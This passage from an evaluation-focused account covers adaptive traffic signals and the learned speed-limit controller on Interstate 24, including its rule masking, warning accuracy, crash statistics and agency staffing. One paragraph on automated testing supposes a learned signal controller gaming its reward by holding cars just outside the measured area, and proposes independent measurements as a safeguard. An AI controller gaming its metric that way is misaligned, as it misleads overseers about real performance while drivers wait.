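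The town could still reasonably go ahead on imperfect evidence. Governing gives an operating cost of about $12,000 a year at the Hub. Even if the true saving were only 9 hours a day, a tenth of the estimate, each hour saved would cost the town about $3.60 in operating costs. The town can also restore the old timings if the system disappoints. Weak evidence may be enough for a cheap and reversible change, provided that someone checks whether it leaves pedestrians or side-street traffic worse off.

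### Choosing the baseline

The measured benefit of a new system depends on the signal timings it is compared with. Gettman and colleagues describe studies that reported 90 percent fewer stops because the old timings were badly outdated, while studies that used recently optimized timings found modest gains. Both results can be accurate. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, the researcher Henry Liu attributes the significant improvement from his own tool in Birmingham, Michigan, to the town's previous fixed-time signals, which were based on old traffic counts. Time at junctions there fell by as much as 20 percent and stops by as much as 30 percent.

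The right baseline depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. Comparing the new system with existing timings shows what residents will notice on the day of the change. To find out whether retiming, repairing detectors or synchronizing clocks could have achieved the same result for less money, the agency needs to compare it with freshly optimized conventional timings. San Anselmo would need a more specific comparison, because new cameras accounted for $25,000 of the roughly $30,000 installation cost and the controller for only $5,000. Running ordinary actuated control with the same cameras would show how much of the benefit came from better detection.

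Comparing an adaptive system with freshly optimized timings can also understate its benefit, because its main advantage is that it keeps adjusting after the engineer leaves. If the agency retimes its signals every four years, the long-term comparison should include plans that are one, two and three years old. Many cost-benefit studies make the opposite mistake and project the first measured gain over the system's whole life, as if the agency would never have retimed the old signals.

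Percentages can also mislead. On Sundays at the quietest junction in the Mesa test, SCATS at times increased the share of green time that cars used by more than 60 percent. But cars used less than a quarter of the green time under either system, and only one or two cars were waiting. An agency should report seconds per person and the number of people affected alongside any percentage.

Gettman and colleagues would prefer to judge signals against fixed targets instead of a previous system. A council's 45-second limit on the average pedestrian wait could serve as one. This avoids both arguments about the old timings and the political difficulty of switching off an expensive new system. However, no controller can meet a delay target if far more cars arrive than the junction can carry.

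### Monitoring after the test

Mesa bought its adaptive system largely to handle seasonal changes in traffic caused by winter visitors and the school calendar. The on-off test covered only one autumn and the start of winter, so it provided little evidence of how well the system handled these changes over a full year. Gettman and colleagues therefore recommend ongoing validation.

Daily monitoring is practical because software can check the signal logs. But if delay rises by 10 percent over a year, an agency cannot tell from the logs alone whether the controller has become worse or the town has grown. Returning to the conventional plan on a few randomly chosen days each season can help the agency tell the difference.

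An agency that retrains its policy every month can't validate each version on the street, because a test that can detect a 4-second change takes 70 days. It can instead put every new version through the same simulations and open-loop checks, reject any that do worse, and use the street test to judge the whole process of retraining and checking. The result applies only while that process stays the same, so if the developer changes the reward or the sensors, the agency needs to start the street test again.

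### What automated testing can take over

Gettman and colleagues built a web tool that calculated the measures for Mesa and compared the two conditions. Analysts marked each file as "on" or "off" by hand and decided what the results meant. The researchers concluded in 2013 that people were still needed to process the data, interpret the findings and write the reports.

Much of that work no longer needs a person. A controller can log which mode actually ran, which would have prevented the mistake over Black Friday. Software can draw up a random schedule, switch the system each morning, exclude faulty days by a rule fixed in advance and run the statistical test. It can also determine whether the system met its target, once the agency has set one. In an example from Gettman and colleagues, the target for smooth flow is met if more than 75 percent of cars arrive on green during 80 percent of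 the time.

Expert analysis can also contain errors. The Mesa study contradicts itself about whether SCATS favoured southbound traffic at the expense of northbound or the reverse. Its table of Bluetooth travel times repeats figures from the GPS runs. A program that produced every table directly from the data and checked the text against the tables could have caught both problems.

People contributed more when a number looked plausible but had an unexpected cause. Someone had to work out that sweepers had torn up the tubes and that the Bluetooth readers were missing the last queue. As with drift, software with access to maintenance records might now find many such causes itself.

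At the main junction, long pedestrian crossing times held up traffic on Power Road. A longer cycle might have helped, but SCATS did not lengthen the cycle. The researchers could measure the result, but they could not tell whether a setting, a deliberate limit or a fault caused it, because they could not observe all the steps in the controller's calculations. Better logs of those calculations would help an engineer or a diagnostic program more than another month of travel times.

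Automated tests are least reliable when the software being tested can learn to satisfy them. A controller rewarded for arrivals on green could hold cars at the edge of the measured area and release them when the lights ahead were about to turn green. Its score would rise while drivers waited just outside that area. An agency can guard against this by keeping some measurements that are not part of the reward and that the vendor does not control, such as pedestrian waits timed with a stopwatch and queues counted beyond the last junction.

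## Fixed limits around a learned controller: speed limits on Interstate 24

On March 8, 2024, a learned controller began setting the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee. The road carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as the first of its kind in the field.

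The signs hang from gantries about half a mile apart, 34 for traffic heading west into Nashville and 33 for traffic heading east. Each of the 67 controllers chooses a limit every 30 seconds. An operator could not approve all 134 decisions a minute one by one, so the developers, at Vanderbilt University, turned the road authorities' requirements into fixed rules that correct the policy's choices before drivers see them.

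### The policy and its training

Each controller receives five numbers. Two are the traffic speed and occupancy at a radar sensor assigned to its sign, usually a little way past it. Two more are the same readings for the next sign upstream, which drivers pass first. The fifth is the limit that the next sign downstream is about to show. The software starts with the last sign on the road and works upstream so that this limit is available. From these five numbers, the policy picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour (mph).

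The reward for each decision at each sign is a weighted sum:

$$r=w_A A+w_S S+w_M M$$

The developers chose the three weights. The adaptability term $A$ penalizes a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term $S$ encourages limits that fall smoothly from one sign to the next ahead of a queue. The mobility term $M$ encourages a high limit when traffic allows it. Without the mobility term, a controller could probably score well by always showing 30 mph.

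The researchers trained eight controllers on a simulated seven-mile stretch of I-24 with four lanes and one busy on-ramp. In the first simulated hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the road and a queue formed. In the second hour, half as many entered and the queue cleared. Because all the controllers shared one policy, it could later run 34 signs in a 17-mile simulation and then 67 on the real road without further training.

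Several choices in this set-up rested on judgement. The researchers chose eight controllers by trial and error, balancing training quality against computing time. They assumed that only 5 percent of drivers would obey the signs, although a driver who obeys also slows the cars behind. They also treated all the signs as identical, with a top limit of 70 mph, although the signs on the real road are not all the same.

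In *MARVEL*, Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023) reported simulated improvements of 63.4 percent in safety over no control and 58.6 percent in mobility over a rule-based system that the state had installed on I-24.

In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) then measured how closely the simulator resembled the road. They used the Wasserstein distance to compare observations from ten simulated runs with those from the peak hours of ten real days. The simulated runs were very similar to one another and the real days less so, but the distance between simulation and road was larger than the distances within either group. The sensors also differed, giving readings every minute in training but every 30 seconds on the road.

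The fixed rules seldom had to correct the policy in this unfamiliar traffic, so the researchers concluded that it worked well despite the mismatch. This is weak evidence, because a speed limit can satisfy every rule and still be a poor choice.

Official and developer accounts also differ on whether the policy is still learning. The state's report on its federal grant, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), says the system is "now learning from real-world scenarios and data inputs". The developers' deployment papers describe a policy trained only in simulation. An agency needs to know which is true, because a policy that keeps updating is much harder to supervise than a fixed one.

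### Four rules applied to a row of signs

The invented example below has eight signs, numbered in the direction of travel, with a queue at sign 5. All speeds are in mph. The decisions start at sign 8 and go back to sign 1.

| Sign | Traffic speed | Policy's preference | After masking | After speed matching | After local maximum | Posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
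| 2 | 64 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 46 | 30 | 30 | **50** | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 38 | 60 | **40** | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | **50** |
| 7 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 | **55** | 55 |

The first rule comes from the MUTCD, the national standard for signs and signals. When a group of signs slows traffic down, the limit may fall by no more than 10 mph from one sign to the next. The safety term in the reward encourages this but cannot guarantee it. The developers therefore added invalid action masking, which removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. If $a^{i-1}$ is the limit at the next sign downstream, sign $i$ may only show a limit $a^i$ that satisfies

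$$a^i\le a^{i-1}+10$$

Sign 5 shows 30, so sign 4 may show only 30 or 40. Suppose the policy gave the five limits, from 30 to 70, probabilities of 2, 8, 20, 60 and 10 percent. Masking sets the last three to zero and scales up the others, so the policy now chooses 30 with a probability of 20 percent and 40 with 80 percent. Before masking, these two limits had a combined probability of only 10 percent. The developers applied masking only in testing and deployment. There is no restriction where traffic speeds up, so sign 6 can show a much higher limit than sign 5.

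The traffic management centre required speed matching to keep posted limits close to actual traffic speeds. The rule applies mainly when the policy picks a very low or very high limit. If the policy picks 30 mph, the software instead posts the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of ten, unless that would break the 10 mph rule. At sign 3, traffic is moving at 46 mph, so the limit becomes 50. If the policy picks 70 mph while the road is crowded, the software also posts the rounded traffic speed instead.

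Zhang and colleagues explain that speed matching makes the limits easy to explain to motorists, even though it prevents "more exotic wave dissipation designs", which might hold traffic below its current speed to break up stop-and-go waves. The rule therefore lets the system warn drivers of slow traffic but gives it little freedom to manage the flow. A state official described the signs to the public in the same way in NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor indicating speed limit changes*, saying that limits would follow the speeds drivers were already going and step them down toward a queue. The official added that the limits were enforceable.

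The third rule caps each sign at its local maximum. Most of the road allows 70 mph, but the state set lower maximums of 65 or 55 on some stretches, including the one nearest downtown Nashville. Operators can also enter a temporary maximum, for example during roadworks. Sign 8 has a maximum of 55, which is not among the policy's inputs, so the software lowers the policy's choice of 70 to 55.

Finally, the software removes isolated jumps in the speed limit to meet what the developers call "local design requirements". Without this step, a driver would pass limits of 30, 60 and 50 at signs 5, 6 and 7, speeding up for half a mile and then slowing down again. The software lowers the middle sign to the higher of its two neighbours, which is 50. The 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives a formula with "min" instead of "max", which uses the lower neighbour, so sign 6 would show 30 and keep drivers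 at that speed for another half mile. The developers have published their code, so an outside engineer can check which formula it uses.

The order of the rules also matters. Suppose an operator enters a temporary cap of 50 mph at sign 2 when the controller has already set sign 1 to 70 because sign 2 was due to show 60. The published procedure does not reapply the mask after the cap, so drivers would face a 20 mph drop unless the operator also lowered sign 1 or a later check caught the problem. The state's control-centre software does check the limits against the constraints before posting them. Since each rule involves only neighbouring signs and a few possible values, a program could also test every combination in advance and find such conflicts without an engineer.

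The four rules would not catch a false radar reading. If the sensors reported free-flowing traffic where cars were stopped in a queue, a row of signs all showing 70 mph would satisfy all of them. Three of the rules do not use traffic data, and the fourth, speed matching, relies on the same radar as the policy.

### How often the policy's choice stood

Zhang and colleagues examined 34 million decisions from the first six months. The table shows what share of the policy's choices went to the sign unchanged and what share each later rule changed. The peak period is the morning for westbound traffic and the afternoon for eastbound.

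| Signs and period | Policy | Speed matching | Local maximum | Isolated jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| All westbound, peak | 78.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| All eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| All eastbound, peak | 84.4% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Westbound 70 mph signs, whole day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0 | 0.3% |
| Westbound 70 mph signs, peak | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0 | 1.8% |
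| Eastbound 70 mph signs, whole day | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0 | 0.3% |
| Eastbound 70 mph signs, peak | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0 | 1.8% |

According to the paper's summary, the policy operates "up to 98% of the time", but that figure excludes every sign with a local maximum below 70 mph. When traffic is light, the policy picks 70 mph at those signs, as it learned to do in training, and the software has to lower the limit. Six of the 34 westbound signs have these lower maximums, and judging by the figures, the software corrected the policy's choice at those signs about 90% of the time.

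These corrections are harmless, and the developers could probably avoid most of them by adding each sign's maximum as a sixth input and retraining the policy. Speed-matching corrections are more informative because they show where the policy chose speeds the control centre would not accept, and they are concentrated in heavy traffic. Even among the 70 mph signs, the rules changed more than one eastbound decision in eight during the afternoon peak. The all-day average is lower because it includes many quiet hours in which any sensible controller would show 70.

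The published shares also count masked decisions as the policy's own. In the row of eight signs, sign 4 would count as the policy's decision, although the policy would have chosen 60 if the mask had not limited it to 30 and 40. The shares therefore do not show how often the MUTCD rule changed the outcome.

Later publicity presented the share as a measure of success. CPS-VO's first-anniversary notice, *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, reports 70 million decisions and "98% effectiveness, with minimal need for intervention". The 98% figure measures how often other software left the learned controller's output unchanged. It doesn't measure the effect on traffic or how much work people did.

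### The work behind each release

People did much of that work before the policy went into use on the road. Technicians installed or upgraded 60 radar units along the corridor and calibrated them by hand. The units can measure individual vehicles, but the state set them to report 30-second averages so that their data would match data from older units elsewhere in Tennessee. The system then averages the readings over 90 seconds to reduce noise, but this delays the first sign of a queue.

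The developers ran the policy in an open-loop test from January 1 to March 8, 2024. When its behaviour was unsatisfactory, they adjusted the rules around it.

Every later version of the software has followed a similar route through five separate environments:

1. Programmers write and debug the new version with live data in a development environment at Vanderbilt.
2. The version runs in a testing environment for about a month, while staff watch its decisions and evaluate its performance.
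3. In the acceptance test, the team connects it to the state's control-centre software and works through a checklist of expected responses. The state has its own demonstration environment.
4. The version goes into the state's production environment and controls the signs.
5. A copy at Vanderbilt mirrors the production system, so that staff can notice and fix disruptions quickly.

The team had completed 16 releases by December 2024. Some refined the speed-limit algorithm and others added functions or data sources, so the policy did not necessarily change with each release. The releases show that a learned controller can need a lot of maintenance even when nobody is retraining it.

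Software could do part of this work by replaying the same difficult mornings for each new version, going through the checklist and reporting every decision that differed from the previous version's. People would still have to judge which differences were acceptable, at least until they had written those judgments down as further tests.

### Warnings and response times

The best evidence for the learned controller concerns its warnings. On a four-mile section of the road, 276 high-definition cameras track individual vehicles. Zhang and colleagues used the camera data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 to simulate cars driving through the recorded traffic. If a simulated car slowed below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should have shown 30 as the car passed it. A warning counted as false if the car's speed stayed above 40 mph.

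| Controller and its input | Data used for grading | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned, radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned, radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned, cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The learned controller missed 11.4 percent of the slowdowns, compared with 25.6 percent for the rule-based one, without giving more false warnings. The comparison is fairly strong because both algorithms ran on the same mornings with the same radar. The rule-based algorithm did not control the signs, so drivers were already responding to the learned controller's limits in the traffic it measured, but this probably made little difference to where queues formed.

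When the researchers graded the learned controller with its own radar data, its success rate rose to 98 percent. The radar missed some brief slowdowns, and because it supplied both the controller's input and the grading data, the resulting mistakes were not counted. An agency without a second source of data would have had no way to notice them. The last row of the table shows that better data could remove almost half of the remaining missed warnings without changing the policy.

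The system also reacts quickly to unexpected congestion. Researchers searched the radar records by hand and found 546 such events between January and June 2024. On average, the learned controller lowered a limit less than a minute after an event began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based algorithm. The control centre's records began more than nine minutes after the start, and 209 of the events had no record there.

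Operators soon began using this speed in another way: they watch for signs that show a low limit at an unusual time or place, then point a camera at the spot. One operator told Castro and Barbour that staff often noticed crashes this way before anyone called the police. Another set the display to show only triggered signs.

These comments are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the learned controller. Castro and Barbour published four staff questionnaires, and only one contains answers about the decision-support software that runs the signs. Those answers appear under the heading for the earlier, rule-based phase. The report also concludes that staff rarely changed or ignored the software's suggestions, but it bases this on interviews rather than a count of how often this happened.

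A correct warning helps only if drivers slow down. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), from the University of Tennessee, compared posted limits with measured speeds from September 2023 to April 2024. Compliance was high in the slow lane and lowest in the fast lane, especially among morning commuters heading into Nashville. Most of those months came before the learned controller was in use. Measured compliance can also make a system look more effective than it is in heavy traffic, because drivers in a queue cannot exceed the limit.

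### Crashes

Zhang and colleagues report in their summary that the system reduced the crash rate by 26 percent and the rate of secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, by 50 percent. They base these claims on monthly figures for the year before and the year after the signs went live on June 20, 2023.

| Crashes per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While signs showed a reduced limit, or would have | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
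| While signs showed the maximum, or would have | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

Total crashes did not fall. The 26 percent figure appears to come from adding the 14 percent decrease under reduced limits to the 12 percent increase at the maximum limit. A better calculation would treat crashes at the maximum limit as a guide to the general trend. Relative to that trend, crashes under reduced limits fell by about 24 percent.

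Even this adjusted figure depends on a reconstruction, because the signs did not exist in the first year. The researchers ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have been active. Gu and Han found that the older radar data was too limited to give a full picture of traffic before the signs, so they used GPS-based speeds instead. If the reconstruction put some crashes in the wrong row, both percentages would change.

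The number of crashes was also small. If crashes are independent, chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the one from 18.4 to 15.8 a month about one time in eight. The learned controller was in use for only 104 of the 366 days in the second year. The researchers combined its results with those of the rule-based system to get a larger sample, and call the analysis preliminary.

Castro and Barbour separate the phases. They compare each one with the average for the same months in earlier years.

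| Phase | All crashes | Rear-end crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New signs, June to September 2023 | 448 to 369 (−18%) | 198 to 164 (−17%) | 6 to 4 |
| Rule-based software, September 2023 to February 2024 | 827 to 822 (−1%) | 359 to 359 (0%) | 14 to 17 |
| Learned controller, March to December 2024 | 1,528 to 1,283 (−16%) | 662 to 510 (−23%) | 27 to 30 |

The 23 percent fall in rear-end crashes gives little reason to credit the learning, because crashes fell just as much in the first phase, before the new decision-support software controlled anything. The fall is still promising, since queue warnings should prevent this kind of crash. The estimated cost of crashes rose by 14 percent, or $32 million, in the learned phase. Castro and Barbour attribute this mainly to serious injuries, but by their own estimates, three more serious-injury crashes would add less than $4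 million, while one fewer fatal crash would save $13.2 million.

Gu and Han published the most careful crash study in October 2025. They used three other freeway sections around Nashville to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the signs, which accounts for trends across the area. Rear-end crashes were 14.0 percent below the prediction (1,130 instead of 1,314), sideswipe crashes were 3.2 percent below, and crashes that caused only property damage were 3.8 percent below. Secondary crashes fell 18 percent, from 213 in the two years before the signs to 174 in the two years after. That decrease is still useful, but much smaller than the 50 percent in the first year's results.

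Their evaluation covers the speed limits and the lane-closure signs together, under both algorithms. Its two sets of crash totals conflict. The counts used for the prediction fell from 2,750 to 2,330, while a table of secondary crashes shows all crashes rising from 2,970 to 3,046. Gu and Han warn that the state keeps crash data in several databases whose differences nobody has fully reconciled. Castro and Barbour checked about five months of records against the cameras and found that the control centre had logged 56 percent of the crashes the cameras detected, while the police-based database contained 45 percent.

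Official summaries have dropped most of these qualifications. The title of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the system with a 14 percent reduction in crashes on the corridor, although that figure applies only to periods with reduced limits. The department's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026) reports that total crashes fell by 18.1 percent, but in Gu and Han's evaluation that figure applies only to suspected serious injuries.

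### Travel times, costs and the test nobody ran

Travel times did not improve as they had in simulation. Castro and Barbour found that the average westbound trip took about 7 percent longer in the learned phase than in earlier years. Gu and Han found that typical westbound delay per mile in peak hours rose 41 percent after the signs went live, from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes. Congestion also began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer.

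Gu and Han suggest that the system's cautious settings may have extended the congested period, but traffic growth could also explain it. Vehicles drove about 6 percent more miles westbound after the signs went live. Peak travel times had been rising by more than three minutes a year before the signs, and they fell by about one minute in the second year with them.

Estimates of the project's value vary as widely as the crash results. Castro and Barbour calculated $4.98 in benefits for every dollar of cost, while Gu and Han calculated $1.13. The first estimate assumes a longer project life, a lower discount rate and almost three times the annual savings from preventing crashes. A single avoided death accounts for 44 percent of those savings. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the decision-support software cost $5.8 million of the project's $74.5 million, and most of the rest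 went to construction. Both ratios cover the whole project, so they don't show whether learning was worth its share of the cost.

The state could have compared the rule-based and learned algorithms more directly by alternating between them. It did not want to switch the system off for a comparison because drivers might lose its benefits. That is a reasonable objection to turning off the signs, but it applies less to alternating the algorithms, since drivers would get warnings either way and nobody knew which version prevented more crashes. At about 140 crashes a month, an alternating test would need roughly 21 months to reliably detect a 10 percent difference, assuming that crashes are independent. Differences in travel time would probably show up much sooner.

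### Validating the sensors first

Castro and Barbour's main lesson is that an agency should have complete, validated field devices and data before it starts to develop a model. The state had planned to build the software on data from the new radar and signs. Supply problems delayed the equipment until June 2023, so the developers had to train on simulated traffic. The report suggests that future projects could also start with data from similar equipment elsewhere. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) repeats the lesson for other agencies.

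The results on I-24 support this advice only in part. A policy with no prior exposure to real traffic gave better warnings than the rules it replaced, and the team used the delay to develop the rest of the software. Waiting for the radar would have postponed the better warnings. However, if the state had settled the sensor interval and local maximums earlier, the developers could have matched the simulator to them.

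The advice applies more strongly to evaluation, because a developer can retrain a policy when better data arrive, but nobody can use the 2024 radar to measure traffic from 2022. If the state had installed and checked the sensors a year before switching on the signs, researchers would not have had to reconstruct when the signs would have been active.

Gu and Han also make a recommendation about who can use the data. Consultants and contractors manage much of the corridor's operational data, which made it hard for outside researchers to get. The Vanderbilt team evaluated its own controller, and the engineering firm Stantec both managed the grant and evaluated the project. Some of the unfavourable findings above come from their work, so there is no sign that they hid poor results. But an outside evaluator with direct access to the sign logs could have reported crashes and travel times separately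 for each algorithm.

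## Staff, vendors and budgets after installation

A university team tested and maintained the software on Interstate 24, but few cities have that kind of help. A small city may have a single signal engineer, who has to maintain a new adaptive system along with every other signal. An agency therefore needs to know before buying how much expert work it will have to supply once the installers leave.

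The most detailed evidence on staff, vendors and budgets after installation dates from 2010, when the National Academies published *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems: Domestic and Foreign State of Practice* (NCHRP Synthesis 403), a survey of agencies that used adaptive control. It covers the generation of systems that includes SCOOT and SCATS, long before the learned controller on Interstate 24.

### What 45 agencies reported in 2010

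Of the 42 North American agencies surveyed, 34 responded, as did 11 agencies in other countries. Most were city or county traffic departments. Each agency counts for more than two percentage points, so small percentage differences mean little. The US Department of Transportation's summary, *Be sure to conduct a detailed evaluation* (2012), lists the vendor Econolite Canada among the Canadian respondents, so at least one answer may have come from a seller.

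The National Academies asked how demanding adaptive systems were compared with conventional signals:

| Type of work | More demanding | About the same | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Maintenance | 60% | 23% | 17% |

For operation, that is about 24 agencies against nine. Sixty percent of agencies said they had too few staff to use their systems fully, and 63 percent said their annual budget was too small. Both questions set a high standard, because an agency could get most of the benefit without full use. But many agencies also said that money for a new system was much easier to find than money to run an old one.

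The National Academies attribute the extra demands to a change in the type of labour. Conventional signals need a lot of routine maintenance, while adaptive ones need people who understand a complicated program. Agencies should expect to need more engineers and fewer technicians. Buyers often missed this because vendors presented adaptive control as a way to save labour.

Some of the survey's cost figures support the vendors. On average, agencies estimated that keeping timings up to date cost 75 percent as much under adaptive control as under conventional control. Individual estimates ranged from a tenth of the conventional cost to four times as much, so the average is a poor guide to what any one city would pay. Physical maintenance also looked cheap. Based on a line the National Academies fitted to the answers, an agency with half its junctions under adaptive control would spend about 35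 percent of its annual budget on those junctions. This may partly reflect newer equipment, since many agencies replaced controllers and communications when they installed the system. Low spending can also result from the shortage that 63 percent of agencies reported.

The nine agencies that found operation less demanding are evidence that adaptive control can save work. Some respondents said they spent less time developing timings and working in the field. However, the National Academies point out that a system can seem easy to an agency that pays a consultant to do everything except daily operation. The answers don't show how many of the nine had moved the work elsewhere.

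### Dependence on the vendor

Vendors and consultants needed about 100 person-days on average to make a system operational, though some took ten days and others a year. They also gave about 25 person-days of initial training. After that, 62 percent of agencies relied on their own staff, 29 percent hired the vendor for major changes and 10 percent contracted out everything.

The National Academies conclude that most of the 62 percent were relying on their own staff because they couldn't afford outside help. Training usually covered only everyday operation, and agencies tended to need the vendor again to add or reconfigure a junction.

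This also makes it hard to trust the agencies' assessments of their own skills. About 77 percent considered their training adequate, and only 18 percent found the working principles difficult, yet some reported problems that suggested they lacked basic knowledge. Staff who have seen only the everyday screens have little way of knowing what else the system can do or what they have set wrongly.

Expertise is also slow to replace. A traffic engineer needed four to six months to gain a general understanding of an adaptive system, and an experienced signal-timing engineer needed about two. Becoming proficient could take years, so one resignation at a small agency could leave nobody who knew the system well.

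Eighty percent of agencies were satisfied with the vendor's technical support. The rest complained mainly about its cost and the lack of local experts. Some vendors had only one hands-on specialist for a whole country because they had too few customers to justify training more. One agency found that its consultant had no expertise in adaptive control and had made mistakes that had to be corrected after installation.

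### Systems that keep running but get worse

The National Academies use the phrase "hibernating mode" for a system that still operates while its performance slowly degrades. A system enters this mode when an agency lacks the expertise to solve a problem and cannot afford or find a consultant. Because the lights still change, nothing forces the agency to make a decision, and the settings become outdated as the road changes. Eventually the agency may replace the system with conventional control.

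Even an adaptive system needs people to update some of its settings, and some vendors' manuals list parameters subject to "ageing". The National Academies call the belief that these systems can adjust themselves indefinitely "one of the biggest myths" about them.

The National Academies say that where an agency had maintained its conventional signals properly, it might be hard for an adaptive system to improve any measure by more than 10 to 15 percent. If average delay was 40 seconds, that is a gain of 4 to 6 seconds. Neglect could erase this gain, for example if a turning lane has no detector and nobody has shortened the main-road green since roadworks ended.

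The survey describes this decline but does not measure it. Most users (79 percent) said their systems had maintained their original performance, but few had evaluated them more than once, and 14 percent had never evaluated them. One agency could retrieve only the previous seven days of data, so it could not compare performance from one year to the next. Agencies with hibernating systems are also among the least likely to notice the decline, because the staff shortage that causes it also leaves no one to measure it.

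A few agencies had switched their systems off. They gave little detail, but the National Academies list the main factors:

- The detectors were in the wrong places, and there were other operational problems.
- Budget cuts, staff reassignments and construction that removed many detectors all came at once.
- Operational problems led one agency to return most of its adaptive signals to ordinary coordinated control, although it did not shut down the whole system.
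- The system was incompatible with ramp metering, the signals that control how fast cars enter a freeway.
- The agency saw no operational benefit and had trouble with hardware and software.

These cases were exceptions. Most of the systems that agencies had installed over the previous 20 years were still running.

### Why large users were happier

In the survey, 73 percent of users said they would install the same system again. One of the survey's charts gives 57 percent, apparently because it counts answers instead of agencies, and an agency that said no could give several reasons. The most common reason for saying no was the cost of operation and maintenance.

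About 90 percent of agencies with 50 or more adaptive junctions would install the same system again, compared with 47 percent of those with fewer. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few agencies. The National Academies think larger users probably had more money, staff and attention from vendors.

Suppose a full-time specialist costs $150,000 a year. That is $1,500 per junction for a city with 100 junctions and $15,000 for a city with ten. At the survey's average installation cost of about $65,000 per junction, the smaller city would spend as much on the specialist in a little over four years as it did on installing the system.

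Satisfaction could also have led to larger systems. Agencies often expanded their adaptive systems, and a city that liked its first 20 junctions was more likely to end up with 60. The survey asked each agency only once, so it cannot separate the two explanations or show that buying more junctions would solve a small city's problems.

Sharing a specialist is a more promising remedy. If ten neighbouring towns, each with ten junctions, jointly employed one engineer, their cost per junction would match the large city's. They would also have only one expert between them, so written records and a trained deputy would be important.

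### Bad detectors or a bad control method

When an adaptive system performs poorly, the agency needs to know whether the fault lies in the control method or in the information the system receives. Users most often named detection (65 percent) and communications (30 percent) as the hardest parts to maintain. Software and hardware were named by only 11 percent each.

The complaints that the National Academies collected, some of them from the survey's chapter on lessons, fall into several groups:

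| Complaint | Probable source | Would a better control method help? |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave detectors, chosen for about half the streets to save money, were extremely unreliable | Detection | Hardly |
| Roadworks tore up detectors and the system went into a "safe mode" | Detection | Partly, if it can work with missing data |
| A single junction kept dropping off line | Communications | Only if the junction can run well alone |
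| Coordinated phases got more green than they needed | Settings | Perhaps, but an engineer should check the limits first |
| The system coped badly with surges before and after events | Control method | Yes |

Heavy congestion is harder to classify, since no signal timing can carry more traffic than the road allows. Asked about periods when demand exceeded capacity, 59 percent of adaptive control users said their systems shortened or eliminated the congestion, and 10 percent said the systems made it worse. Another 23 percent gave a variety of answers, mostly that the system did not help. The National Academies combine these last two groups and overstate the finding by reporting that about 33 percent of users found adaptive control counterproductive.

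An agency can separate the causes of poor performance by comparing days when every detector worked with days when some had failed. If the system does well when every detector works, the agency should spend its money on detectors. The comparison requires a record of which detectors were working, and one agency said it could not identify a camera failure unless somebody watched the junction all the time. Software can now do much of this tedious work for staff.

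### Delaware's statewide system

These problems also affect newer technology, as in Delaware. In 2019 the state's transport department (DelDOT) won a federal grant, worth nearly $5 million according to Technical.ly, to build a system that forecasts traffic, detects incidents and changes signal timings. When the grant ended, according to DelDOT's *Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Integrated Transportation Management System (AI-ITMS) Final Report 2023* (2024), the system monitored 89 percent of the state's permanent traffic devices, and forecast-based signal control was working for one group of signals on US 13. The department did not yet know whether the software could handle all of the state's 1,200 or more signals.

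Bad or late data limited the new software. On freeways it took an average of 14 minutes and 33 seconds to detect an incident, against a target of ten minutes. FHWA attributes most of the delay to the state's existing system, which was slow to pass on the readings, so faster detection software would have helped little. Results also depended on how closely roadside devices were spaced. The software detected 87 percent of incidents on Interstate 95 but only 56 percent on Delaware Route 1. The state's own summary gives "over 80% accuracy" for the two roads together.

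Staff also had to learn what the alerts meant. The software counts any unusual change in traffic as an incident, while operators mainly log crashes and obstructions, so the software recorded far more incidents than operators did. DelDOT rated the email alerts 100 percent accurate but noted that the alerts gave operators no information they could act on.

The central signal software restarted every week, and each time the new system lost detector data. The developers filled the gaps with historical values, which keeps the forecasts running. But the models also retrain automatically, so the filled values need labels to keep them out of the training data. DelDOT recommends monitoring data quality, keeping backup sources and training models to tolerate missing data.

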